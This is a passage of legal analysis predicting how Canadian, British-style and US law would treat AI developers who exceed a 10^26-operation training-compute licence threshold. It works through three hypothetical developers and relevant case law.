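The results below are reasoned predictions, since no court has tried such a case. The Canadian column uses the illustrative clause. The British-style clause makes the developer prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offense. The American statute punishes anyone who "knowingly trains an AI model with more than 10^26 operations without a license." The British-style clause and the American statute count the same operations as the illustrative clause. In each case, the prosecution has proved the operations described.

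| Developer | Canada | British-style clause | U.S. statute requiring knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound controls, 2.5 percent over | Acquittal likely | Acquittal likely | Acquittal almost certain |
| Written program, ignored alarm | Conviction very likely | Conviction likely | Acquittal somewhat more likely |
| Thought reinforcement learning did not count | Conviction very likely | Conviction likely | Conviction slightly more likely |

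#### A careful developer with a bad estimate

The developer performs 9.0 × 10^25 operations on its own chips, measured accurately. A contractor generates private synthetic data for the same model. The developer estimates the contractor's share at 5 × 10^24 from the contract and the amount of text delivered, and stops at what it believes is a total of 9.5 × 10^25. It has checked its estimates for the first two batches against the contractor's cloud bills, and the figures matched. For later batches, the contractor uses a much larger model without saying so, which brings its true share to 1.25 × 10^25 and the total to 1.025 × 10^26.

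The prosecutor's best argument is that the developer left a margin of only 5 × 10^24. If the contractor used twice the compute it claimed, the run would reach the threshold, so the developer had good reason to check every bill, which would have cost almost nothing. The court that convicted Imperial Oil for failing to test an additive might agree.

The developer would answer that the contract required notice of any change of model and that the early checks gave it no reason for suspicion. It could cite *R. v. Harris*, in which a captain successfully defended a fisheries charge. His crew had followed his instructions for well over a year, so he could reasonably expect them to continue. In Canada the developer's defense should succeed, because the law does not require perfection, but a strict judge could convict.

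A British court would examine the developer's sampling closely. In *Garrett v. Boots the Chemists* (1980), a large retailer had told its suppliers to obey the safety rules for pencils but had not tested samples, and it lost its due-diligence defense. This developer did check samples, which makes its case much stronger. Under the American statute, the prosecutor would have to prove that someone at the company knew the true total, but nobody did.

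#### A written program and an ignored alarm

The developer has a thick compliance manual, a trained officer and an alarm that sounds when two compute counts differ by more than 10 percent. On day 40 the gap reaches 12 percent. The engineer on call closes the alarm as a "known issue" without the second person's approval that the manual requires. The run ends at 1.08 × 10^26. According to the records, engineers closed 31 of that year's 40 alarms without a second approval, and the board received only a monthly count of closed alarms.

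The developer's strongest argument is that the engineer broke a sensible rule. Under *Sault Ste. Marie* and *Tesco*, a junior employee's carelessness is not automatically the company's. That argument could well succeed if this had been the only mishandled alarm, but the prosecutor can point to 30 others. The company's leaders had a rule but no way of knowing whether anyone followed it, which looks like the "paper scheme" that Lord Reid warned about. The British prediction is slightly less certain because the findings in *Tesco* were generous to a system that had also failed to catch false records.

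The American case would depend on what the engineer knew. American law normally treats what employees know at work as known to the company, so prosecutors could convict the company using a message in which the engineer admitted that the higher count was right, without proving what its leaders knew. But an engineer who was tired and assumed the alarm was false would not have known that the higher count was right. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that prosecutors can sometimes rely on wilful blindness instead, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court limited it to people who believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it.

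Repeated warnings do not guarantee a conviction either. American prosecutors charged FedEx with helping distribute illegal drugs after officials allegedly warned it several times about online pharmacies. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that they could prove what the company knew and intended. Those charges required proof of intent as well as knowledge, so they were harder to prove than a charge of knowingly training a model without a license would be.

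#### An honest mistake about reinforcement learning

The developer uses 9.2 × 10^25 operations for pre-training. During reinforcement learning, it uses another 4 × 10^24 to generate the model's attempts and 7 × 10^24 to adjust the model in response. Its meters correctly record all 1.03 × 10^26 operations. The head of training thinks the statute covers only pre-training. A company lawyer agrees in a two-line email, and nobody asks the agency for a ruling.

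The defense should first dispute that the developer committed the prohibited act. Because courts sometimes read an ambiguous criminal statute in the accused's favor, the developer could argue that generating attempts changes nothing in the model and is therefore not training. Without those operations the total is 9.9 × 10^25, and the developer is innocent whatever it believed. This argument would be good if the statute said only "training," but it is much weaker under the illustrative clause, which counts every operation that "helped to shape the model."

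Once the attempts count, the prosecutor can argue that the developer knew every relevant number and misread the law. In Canada, misreading the law is no defense unless the developer relied on an official's advice. In Britain, the developer could argue that getting legal advice is a reasonable precaution against committing an offense. A detailed opinion from a specialist might carry some weight, but a two-line email would probably not be enough. Relying on the email would also risk disclosure of the company's other communications with its lawyers on the subject.

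The American result is the hardest to predict. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about imitation drugs, the Supreme Court said a defendant can be guilty if he knows which substance he is selling, even if he does not know the law controls it. By analogy, a developer that knows how many computing operations it used has the required knowledge. But in *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the Court required proof that a man who bought food stamps knew the purchase was unauthorized. If a court followed *Liparota*, or if Congress had written "willfully" instead of "knowingly," the developer would probably be acquitted. On the more likely reading, which follows *McFadden*, a court would convict a developer that measured its compute accurately but misread the statute, while the knowledge requirement would protect one whose engineers closed alarms without looking.
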